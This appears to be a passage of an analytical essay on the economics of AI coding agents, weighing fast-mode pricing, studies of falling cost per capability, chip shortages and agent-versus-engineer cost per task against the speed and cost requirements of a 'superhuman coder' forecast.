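In 2026, AI companies began selling faster versions of their leading models at a premium. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation promises up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, but no shorter wait for the first token. Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to the launch article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so fast mode could raise that to about 130. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same maximum speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol.

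If tokens come s times as fast and cost m times as much each, a copy costs s × m times as much per second to run, so a fixed budget buys fewer copies by the same factor. With an exponent of 2, each faster copy is worth s² copies at the original speed, so the parallel labour that the budget buys changes by a factor of s² / (s × m), or s / m. Paying for speed is therefore worthwhile only if the price per token rises by a smaller factor than the speed. With an exponent of 1, the labour changes by a factor of 1 / m, so paying more per token for speed is never worthwhile.

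Early fast modes failed this test. Willison (2026) reported in *7th February 2026* that the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. A fixed budget would pay for a fifteenth as many agents and 0.42 times as much parallel labour. The software company WorkOS reports that fast mode for GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex gives 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the credits. That comes to 0.6 times as much labour. WorkOS also found, in four runs of each, that the same work took 2,230 seconds through Codex and 1,544 through OpenAI's programming interface. The paid speed-up therefore did little more than recover speed that customers could get by using the programming interface.

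Premiums have since come down. *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page lists the fast version at $20 and $100. If the fast version is also 2.5 times as fast, which neither page states, a fixed budget would buy 1.25 times as much labour. Anthropic's fast output tokens cost $150 per million on Opus 4.6 and $40 on Opus 5.5. These prices reflect how scarce chips are and how much customers will pay, as well as the cost of running the models.

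Customers' choices also give some evidence about the exponent. *Inference economics of language models* could match 2024 market data only by assuming that a token's value rises with about the cube of its speed. A stream k times as fast delivers k times as many tokens per second, each worth k³ times as much, so it would be worth k⁴ ordinary streams. This exponent of 4 is twice Lifland's. But a person waiting for a reply has more reason to pay for speed than a company with agents working overnight. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool recommends the standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

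### How fast agents work, and what they wait for

Fast modes offer at most 2.5 times the speed, so most of a 30-fold gain has to come from elsewhere. Agents may already have some of it, since Lifland and Jurkovic found in METR's data that they were five times as fast as people. That would leave a sixfold gap, which a fast mode could narrow by a factor of 2.5. To close the rest, agents would need to cut their token use by a factor of about 2.4, and everything else they do would have to speed up as well.

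The fivefold lead depends on which people the agents are compared with. Many of METR's human testers were new to the code they worked on, like the contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers. An agent five times as fast as the contractors would at best match the maintainers, and at worst take 3.6 times as long. The superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, who is more like a maintainer than a newcomer. Lifland and Jurkovic expect familiarity to matter less on longer projects, because a newcomer has time to learn the code.

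Token speeds have hardly risen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 60 tokens per second in 2024, slightly more than Opus 5 does. The models belong to different product lines and probably differ in size, but the comparison shows no trend that would by itself make agents 30 times faster.

Generating tokens faster also doesn't shorten the time an agent spends compiling code or running tests. At five times human speed, an agent takes 96 minutes to do a job that takes a human eight hours. If tools take up 54% to 73% of that time, as in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, an agent whose model produced tokens instantly would still be only 7 to 9 times as fast as the human. To be 30 times as fast, it would have to finish the whole job, including tool use, in 16 minutes.

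Experiments can take much longer to run than tests, which limits how much a faster coder speeds up research. Suppose a researcher spends two hours coding an experiment that runs for six. A coder 30 times as fast cuts the two hours to four minutes, but the whole cycle still takes just over six hours, only 1.3 times as fast as before. More computing power lets a company run more experiments side by side. Trammell points out that it doesn't shorten any one of them, because some computations have to wait for earlier ones, and only advances such as faster chips would reduce that wait. The superhuman coder milestone covers writing the experiment but not waiting for its results, so a company could reach it and speed up its research much less than its coding.

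People who specify and check the work add another delay. In a theoretical model of work shared between people and AI, Liang (2026) treats decisions that need human judgment as work that agents cannot speed up. Better agents reduce the human effort per task, but that effort still grows in proportion to the task's size. If a person must spend 48 minutes instructing an agent and reviewing its work on what used to be an eight-hour job, the job can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the agent is.

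## How fast does the price of a given capability fall?

The delay formula depends heavily on how fast costs fall each year. Lifland started from a single study by Epoch AI and allowed for token prices falling by a factor of 10 to 10,000 a year. Later studies measured the decline across more models and a longer period, and their central estimates are near or below the bottom of that range.

### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

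Most of these studies pick a benchmark score and find the price of the cheapest model that reached it at each date. They fit a line to the logarithm of that price over time, and the slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year. The result applies to a customer who switches models whenever a cheaper one is good enough.

Epoch AI's original study, which AI 2027 relied on, tracked prices per token on six benchmarks. The declines it found ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. In data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200-fold. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

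A price per token can mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so one of them can charge less per token than an older model and still cost more per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They took token counts from Epoch AI's test runs and multiplied them by the lowest prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they then fitted

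log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The term with b allows for better models costing more, so c measures how the cost changes at a fixed score, and the yearly factor is e^(−c). The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Yearly factor | 90% interval | Factor for open-weight models only |
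|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too little data |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to the work of a superhuman coder, is the weakest. It rests on only 13 observations, and its interval runs from costs rising by almost half each year to costs falling 32-fold each year.

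In September 2026 Epoch AI published *The plunging price of thought*, in which Emberson and Roodman also counted the tokens that models use. They found that the cost of a given level of performance fell about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science, chess puzzles and puzzle games, but not coding. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes an example from the study. OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. That is a 725-fold drop, or at least 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the study's overall rate of 13-fold.

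### Pricing every model on sale

A threshold study uses only the few models that set the lowest price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used about 500 models, combining their posted prices with a capability scale estimated from scores on 64 benchmarks. The method, which economists have long applied to computers, fits

log(price per token) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is how much more a more capable model costs, and the change in the month effect is the change in price at constant quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Given β, the improvement in their capability alone would have raised it by 0.58 a year. The log price at constant quality therefore fell by 0.51 a year, which means that prices fell about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

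This estimate is sensitive to the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the scale, and Zhu found signs that six of them might have leaked into training data. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the yearly log decline from 0.89 to 0.38. The index can change even when the ranking doesn't, because it depends on how far apart the models are on the scale.

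Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The data don't show whether this price is rising or falling. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year in logs, another falls by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. Zhu measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all the earlier months, so the index leaves out any change in a model's own token use. Zhu reported a per-task result in the paper's first version in August 2026 but withdrew it in a November revision.

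### The delay each rate implies

These are the times the different rates imply for a 30-fold gap:

| Yearly factor | Source of the rate | Time to close a 30-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Zhu, price per token across all models | 6.7 years |
| 5 | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 1.5 years |
| 13 | Epoch AI, 2026 study | 1.3 years |
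| 50 | Epoch AI, original study, median | 10 months |
| 200 | Epoch AI, original study, median from January 2024 | 8 months |

Lifland's median of 6.9 months would require costs to fall about 370-fold a year, faster than any rate in the table. FutureSearch's 13.5 months would require about 21-fold a year, still faster than the newer studies found. Because 27,000 is 30 cubed, falling prices alone would take three times as long to close the 27,000-fold gap in parallel labour as to close a 30-fold gap.

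### Why the estimates differ

Costs have fallen faster for more difficult capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 1.7-fold a year for models in the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 31-fold for those in the highest. They suggest that developers of stronger models may have made more use of techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. The rate also varies by subject. In Epoch AI's 2026 study, costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on games (7- to 9-fold a year) and 50% to 52% on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year). A superhuman coder would be at the difficult end of any scale, which is a reason to expect its cost to fall quickly.

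Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are below those of Epoch AI's original study. They counted tokens per question, left out the period before April 2024, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens may explain less of the gap than it seems to. According to a passage from Epoch AI quoted on a personal blog, Simian Words, the cost of running the tests had fallen at similar rates to the price per token, with the largest difference being between 200-fold and 400-fold a year. But the data in that study ended in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. Epoch AI's later figure of 13 accounts for token counts, and it is much closer to the MIT estimates than to Epoch AI's earlier median.

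Most of these figures do not price tokens in the mix a coding agent uses. The exception is the SWE-bench Verified estimate, in which Gundlach and colleagues included the stored text that agents re-read, though they had only current prices for it. Zhu assumes three input tokens for every output token and no discount for stored text. *TraceLab* showed how far agents depart from these assumptions, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the open model Kimi K3. In a set of coding tasks at the model's lowest effort setting, stored text made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the bill, while output made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. An agent's costs could therefore fall faster or more slowly than Zhu's index, depending on whether the provider cuts its price for fresh input, stored text or output.

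A list price also includes the provider's profit. To get closer to the cost of production, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the hardware. They then divided out the improvement in chips. For GPQA Diamond, this reduced the 4.6-fold decline to 3.2-fold, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. At that rate, a 30-fold gap takes 2.9 years to close. They assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the source they cite gives 30% more performance per dollar, a slightly smaller gain that would raise the share from algorithms to 3.5-fold. The 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 is much wider than that difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.2-fold figure half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress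 and splits the rest among three other measures, noting that the figure is much lower than other estimates.

Companies cannot keep cutting prices for long by shrinking their profit margins. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models carry a gross margin of 50%. If so, competition could halve their price once, which equals less than four months of decline at 10-fold a year. On the mathematics benchmark, costs fell 11.7-fold a year for all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight ones. If shrinking margins explain much of that difference, the higher figure is a poor guide to the next few years.

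The cheapest adequate model and the best model follow different cost trends. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. Ord also sees rising costs at the frontier. Each new record took a larger model or more reasoning, and scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast once the researchers held spending constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by price tier and finds that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, with almost no trend among flagship models. A forecaster who wants to know when a fixed skill becomes affordable should use the trend for the cheapest adequate model, because the best model's capability keeps changing.

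Zhu and the threshold studies still disagree when only the cheapest models are compared. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the top quartile. By July 2026 more than 250 models passed either mark, so neither was still demanding. The per-token measure also misses any saving from shorter answers. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and tasks.

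### When a capability has just appeared

The first superhuman coder would by definition be a new capability, so the early rate of price decline matters most for forecasts about it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that in Epoch AI's 2026 study the cost of reaching a record score fell about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates equal 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines a year. The slowdown was pronounced in only three of the five benchmarks, but it is consistent with the faster declines that Gundlach and colleagues found at high scores.

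Suppose the quarterly rate, measured in logs, declines in a straight line between those two values. A cost that starts falling when the capability appears would then drop 30-fold in about 11 months, compared with 16 months at the average rate of 13-fold a year. This supports a shorter delay than the newer averages suggest. But the superhuman coder's 30-fold gap is measured from human cost. If the first capable system costs ten times as much as an engineer, its cost would take seven months to fall to the human level, and those are the months of fastest decline. The remaining 30-fold fall would take almost 16 months more, so in this case the faster early decline saves hardly any time on the cost and speed step.

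It is also unclear why prices fall so quickly at first. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level of capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though Pplware notes that the study does not test this. If this explanation is right, much of the early fall is in profit, and the company could have run its system at the lower cost from the start. Developers may also train small models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the price of a given score fall faster than the price of the useful work it is meant to represent.

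Coding projects may also leave less room than these benchmarks for cutting token use. A science question may need only one short answer, so a later model can use far fewer tokens by reasoning less. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often inherently take more steps. An agent that has to read a large codebase, change it and run the tests cannot skip most of that work. No study here measures the price of month-long software projects, so applying the 75-fold rate to them would be a guess.

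### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Prices can also stop falling because demand outgrows supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens, judging by rough indicators, was growing about tenfold. If both trends continue, Epoch expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive. Everyday users might hardly notice, because small models are improving quickly enough to handle what these users already do with AI.

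Long-running coding agents are more exposed to a shortage because chips must re-read the agents' long histories at every step. Epoch AI calculated that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in service at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million per second for inputs of 128,000 tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The calculation assumes a model the size of Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI believes is considerably smaller than GPT-5.5.

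Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Yet in November 2026 Epoch AI still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. Demand inside the AI companies may be growing fastest. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace cannot last long, because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

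List prices show little sign of a general rise so far. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, less than for Opus 5, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Companies can also ration access without changing the price, and Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

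But Zhu's index rose by 0.05 in logs between January and July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. This could be an early effect of scarcity, or it could be chance. Quality-adjusted prices usually fall in steps when cheap new models arrive, and two months in 2025 account for half of the whole decline. Seven flat months therefore do not show that the trend has ended.

For the company that builds a superhuman coder, the market price matters less than the number of chips it has. The milestone allows the company to use 5% of its own compute, and higher token prices do not change how many agents that 5% can run. They only increase the revenue the company gives up by not selling the capacity to customers. A shortage of chips or electricity would be more serious if it slowed the company's own growth.

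Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the work 3.2-fold a year and that the company's computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the world. The number of agents it can run then grows by the product of the two, about 11-fold a year. If its engineering staff stays the same size, going from one agent per engineer to 30 takes about 17 months. If shortages stopped its capacity from growing, the same increase would take 2.9 years through better algorithms alone.

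## Do agents at the limit of their ability cost less than people?

To estimate the delay from how fast prices fall, a forecaster also needs the starting price. Lifland and Jurkovic took their starting price from METR's data, in which agents already cost less than people. Ord found in a later METR chart that some models cost as much as people, or more, on the longest tasks they could manage. Both can be right, because an agent's cost relative to a person's rises steeply as a task approaches the limit of the agent's ability.

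### METR's agents in early 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the agents' cost advantage by eye from a chart in METR's time-horizon paper. They based their adjustment on the average, which has agents five to ten times cheaper than people. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the Alignment Forum version of their forecast, also gives a figure for the median task, on which agents are about 30 times cheaper. A few expensive tasks can produce a difference like this. For example, if a person does three tasks for $100 each and an agent does them for $1, $3 and $40, the agent is 33 times cheaper on the median task but less than seven times cheaper overall ($44 against $300).

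The choice of figure matters for the forecast because agents 30 times cheaper than people would already have met the superhuman coder's cost requirement, leaving only speed to improve. The average is a better guide to a company's total bill, but even the average may be too optimistic for a superhuman coder, since the expensive tasks are probably the hard ones and it would spend much of its time on those.

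### Ord's hourly cost

To compare agents with people, Ord uses a human-equivalent hourly cost, which is the cost of an AI's attempt at a task divided by the hours a skilled human would need for it. An agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. Ord asks how this figure, measured at each model's 50% time horizon, changes from one model to the next. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs per task both triple every year, but if costs grow faster than horizons, each record-setting model is less competitive with human labour than the last.

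METR's total spending can't answer the question, because METR often keeps an agent running long after its results have stopped improving. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation, which plots the time horizon that each model reaches as the spending per task rises. If a model reaches a horizon of h hours by spending c dollars on a task, then

hourly cost = c / h

log h = log c − log(hourly cost)

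The chart has logarithmic scales, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. The cost of human work roughly follows one of these lines, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. A model's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Ord marks two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the curve touches the cheapest line it reaches. There, 1% more spending buys a 1% longer horizon, and beyond it the hourly cost rises. At the "saturation point", the slope has dropped to a tenth, so 10% more spending buys only 1% more horizon. Ord acknowledges that a tenth is an arbitrary cutoff. These are the hourly costs he reads from the chart, with the cost of an attempt wherever he gives a task length:

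| Worker | Where on its curve | Hourly cost | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | Any length | $120 | $120 per hour of work |

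GPT-5 costs about a ninth as much as an engineer on 45-minute tasks and the same as an engineer on two-hour tasks. The two-hour tasks are only 2.7 times as long, but each GPT-5 attempt at one costs about 25 times as much as an attempt at a 45-minute task.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending accounts for part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of AI agents will fall further behind the headline time horizons.

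Ord lists several weaknesses in the evidence. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate the strength of the correlation. Some models do not submit an answer until the last possible moment, which puts a jump at the end of the curve and makes its plateau hard to locate. The OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older model, o1, and could be several times too high. Dividing them by three would lower o3 to $117 an hour at its full horizon, just under the human rate, and GPT-5 to $40 on two-hour tasks. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. Ord thinks this supports the dollar figures having been somewhat high.

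The two cheapest models also make the trend over time less clear. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was much more capable, yet its lowest hourly cost was the same. The chart is stronger evidence that a model becomes expensive near the limit of its ability than that each generation costs more than the last.

### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that a new capability can be expensive at first but does not stay expensive for long. Every model Ord considered was among the best available when it came out, so his analysis leaves out the cheaper models that later match them. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate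 of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimated that costs for AI in general fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

At Ord's figure of $350 an hour, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as an engineer. That gap closes in eight months if costs fall fivefold a year, and in less than six if they fall tenfold. On these figures, Ord is right that usable AI arrives later than the headline trend suggests, but the lag is well under a year.

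The lag will keep growing, as Ord predicts, only if hourly costs at the frontier keep rising. To use invented numbers, if hourly costs tripled each year while the cost of any fixed capability fell tenfold, the lag would grow by ln(3) / ln(10) = 0.48 years each year. Two capabilities that appeared a year apart would become affordable almost 18 months apart, and the affordable time horizon would grow only about two thirds as fast as METR's. Ord did not estimate how fast hourly costs were rising, so the real slowdown could be much smaller or larger.

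The starting price matters more for a superhuman coder, which has to do each task for a thirtieth of the human cost. If it starts as far below human cost as METR's agents, and costs fall tenfold a year, it will reach that level in six to nine months. If it starts at o3's $350 an hour, its cost has to fall 88-fold, which takes 23 months at the same rate. The first system able to do a superhuman coder's work will by definition be near the limit of its ability, so the longer wait is a real possibility.

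Epoch AI also gives reasons why costs might not keep falling at this rate. Models below a certain size may never have strong general abilities as agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learn from a large model's output also tend to be brittle, which their benchmark scores can hide.

### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

The cost per task can rise simply because agents are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this from a rise in the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. If one agent does a job that takes an engineer an hour for $6, and its successor does a job that takes the engineer eight hours for $48, the cost per task has risen eightfold, but both agents cost 5% of what the engineer would. Developers can repeat this kind of progress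 many times without making AI less competitive.

The alternative is to reach longer tasks by spending a larger share of the human cost, but the agent soon costs more than the person. Redwood Research gives the example of a field where doubling the horizon takes eight times as much inference compute. The human cost doubles, so the AI's cost as a share of it quadruples. An agent that starts at 5% of the human cost reaches 20% after one doubling, 80% after two and 320% after three. GPT-5's costs on Ord's chart rose slightly faster than this.

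Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents handling larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. It names the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. Its charts use made-up data to illustrate the distinction, so they don't show which kind of progress happened.

Ord's measure already allows for task size because it divides cost by the hours a person would need. His figures also fit part of Redwood Research's account, since every model on the chart cost a third of an engineer's rate or less at its sweet spot, and agents can do a great deal of work in that region without large spending. The two analyses differ over whether new models extend the cheap region as fast as they extend the maximum horizon. Comparing the sweet spots of successive models from one developer, at actual prices, would help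 settle the question.

Comparing hourly rates also assumes that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. A working program may be worth far more than eight separate hours of programming, and a company might pay $500 an hour for a project that none of its staff could do. Agents could therefore find buyers while they still cost more per hour than people. But if an engineer could do the same project for $120 an hour, the company has no reason to pay more for an AI, however much the project is worth.

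### The cost of a success

Ord's hourly cost covers a single attempt, and at the 50% horizon half of all attempts fail. Let a be the cost of an attempt, c the cost of checking the result, and p the chance of success. The company always pays a + c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails and the company is back where it started, so the expected cost E of a success is

E = a + c + (1 − p) × E

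E = (a + c) / p

Even if checking is free, this doubles the hourly costs at the 50% horizon. GPT-5's $120 becomes $240 per hour of completed work, and o3's $350 becomes $700.

In this invented example, a task takes an engineer two hours and costs $240 in wages. An agent's attempt costs $20 in tokens and succeeds half the time, and an engineer spends 15 minutes, or $30, checking each result. Each success then costs ($20 + $30) / 0.5 = $100 on average, less than half the engineer's $240. If tokens became free, a success would still cost $60, because an engineer has to check two attempts on average. A forecaster who applies a yearly decline in token prices to the whole $100 would therefore overestimate the savings.

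The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. The second assumption is often false. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, and no number of retries will help with those. A company might instead let the agent try once and give any failure to a person whose work costs w:

expected cost = a + c + (1 − p) × w

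In the example this comes to $50 + $120 = $170, which is $70 less than using the engineer from the start. An attempt is worth making whenever a + c is less than p × w, so an agent that fails half the time can still save money, but it doesn't replace the engineer.

### How the cost grows with longer tasks

The simplest model of failure gives the agent the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it completes half of all five-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of ten-hour tasks and an eighth of 15-hour tasks. For a task of t hours and a 50% horizon of h hours,

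p = 2^(−t/h)

The average number of attempts per success, 1/p, then grows exponentially with the length of the task. METR's logistic curve implies much slower growth:

1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β

If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of METR's range, β is about 0.86. The table compares the two formulas using two invented inputs, a five-hour horizon for the agent and a combined cost of an eighth of the human price for each attempt and its check.

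| Task length | Attempts per success, constant failure rate | Cost relative to a person | Attempts per success, METR's curve | Cost relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | 14% | 1.3 | 16% |
| 5 hours | 2 | 25% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 hours | 4 | 50% | 2.8 | 35% |
| 20 hours | 16 | 200% | 4.3 | 54% |
| 40 hours | 256 | 3,200% | 7 | 87% |

With a constant failure rate, the agent stops being cheaper than a person at 15 hours. Making it ten times cheaper raises that limit only to about 32 hours, while making its horizon ten times longer raises it to 150 hours. In this model, reliability therefore matters far more than price for long projects. With METR's curve instead, the agent stays cheaper than a person up to about 48 hours.

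A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. In METR's data it is four to six times shorter, which counts somewhat against the constant rate. But METR's curve is an average over many kinds of task, and a task eight times as long as the agent's horizon is far from the lengths where the curve is most reliable. Neither formula reliably predicts the cost of a month-long project.

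Splitting up the work can also make an agent cheaper than a person. With a constant failure rate, the 20-hour task costs twice as much when an agent does it as when a person does. If a company can split it into four five-hour pieces and check each one before starting the next, each piece takes two attempts on average, and the total drops to 25% of the human cost. This works only when the pieces separate cleanly and the checks catch errors before later work depends on them.

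Agents can also find and repair their own mistakes, which the assumption of a constant rate of fatal errors leaves out. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how this works in software engineering (SWE) when results are easy to check. The agent writes tests and keeps revising the program until it passes them, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. In two large software projects, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work after a person spent an hour or two writing instructions.

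Redwood Research used this and similar demonstrations to tentatively estimate that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon was between a month and several years for easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. An agent with a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of five hours would complete a month of work about once in 11 billion attempts. A horizon measured on one kind of task can therefore be useless for predicting failure on another.

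Redwood Research's estimate assumes a total budget, including experiments, about equal to the cost of a human. An agent that spent the whole budget would at best match that cost, and if it succeeded half the time, each success would cost twice as much as a person's. The tasks are also unusually favourable to agents. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on them are around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and says that most AI research isn't like this. On a difficult AI research task, the same setup made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress, and wasted much of its time waiting for experiments. In the software projects, the agent wrote low-quality code and tended to stop too early.

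### What agents cost in late 2026

Several claims about 2025 models no longer describe the best agents. On Ord's chart, GPT-5 and o3 reached their limits on tasks of about two hours, but agents can now do far longer work when it is easy to check. His figures of $120 and $350 an hour are for those older models, and METR's advantage of five to ten times is for agents from early 2025 or before. Newer tests report the cost of an attempt, but usually not the human working time needed to calculate an hourly cost.

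Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports a small test by the technology site VentureBeat in November 2026. VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave each model three attempts at each fault, with up to 70 tool calls per attempt. The last column of the table below adds a hypothetical checking cost of $20 per attempt, for ten minutes of an engineer's time.

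| Model | Attempts passed, out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per pass | Cost per pass with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 | $39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 | $37 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 | $62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 | $75 |

Even Fable's $8.90 would pay for less than five minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, so running these models clearly costs less than paying a person to find and fix a fault in an unfamiliar program. If an engineer has to check every attempt, the models' cost ranking nearly reverses, and the model with the lowest running cost becomes the most expensive. With checking included, Opus costs less than an engineer only if the engineer would need more than about 18 minutes per fault.

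Fable cost three times as much as Opus 5.5 in the test, more than token prices alone would suggest, because it made more tool calls and wrote more. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Fable's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below the previous version's and twice those of Opus. The two models differed by one pass, which could easily be chance. None of the four models fixed the hardest fault, in which two errors hid each other, so the average cost per pass can't be used to estimate the cost of that repair.

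Agents' Last Exam (ALE) covers a wider range of work, with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 22% of tasks at an average cost of $15.70 per task, while GPT-5.5 passed 24% at $3.80. Each pass therefore cost about $71 for Fable 5 and $16 for GPT-5.5, not counting the cost of checking the results. A person paid $120 an hour would earn those amounts in about 36 and 8 minutes. Fable 5 passed no tasks in the hardest tier, so it has no finite cost per pass there.

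OpenAI claims much lower costs for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, counting partial credit, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI also claimed more than twice Fable's pass rate on a set of legal assignments, at about a sixth of the cost. If those costs are also per task, each pass cost less than a twelfth as much. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. This supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord, since a company that waited less than three months could get a better result for much less.

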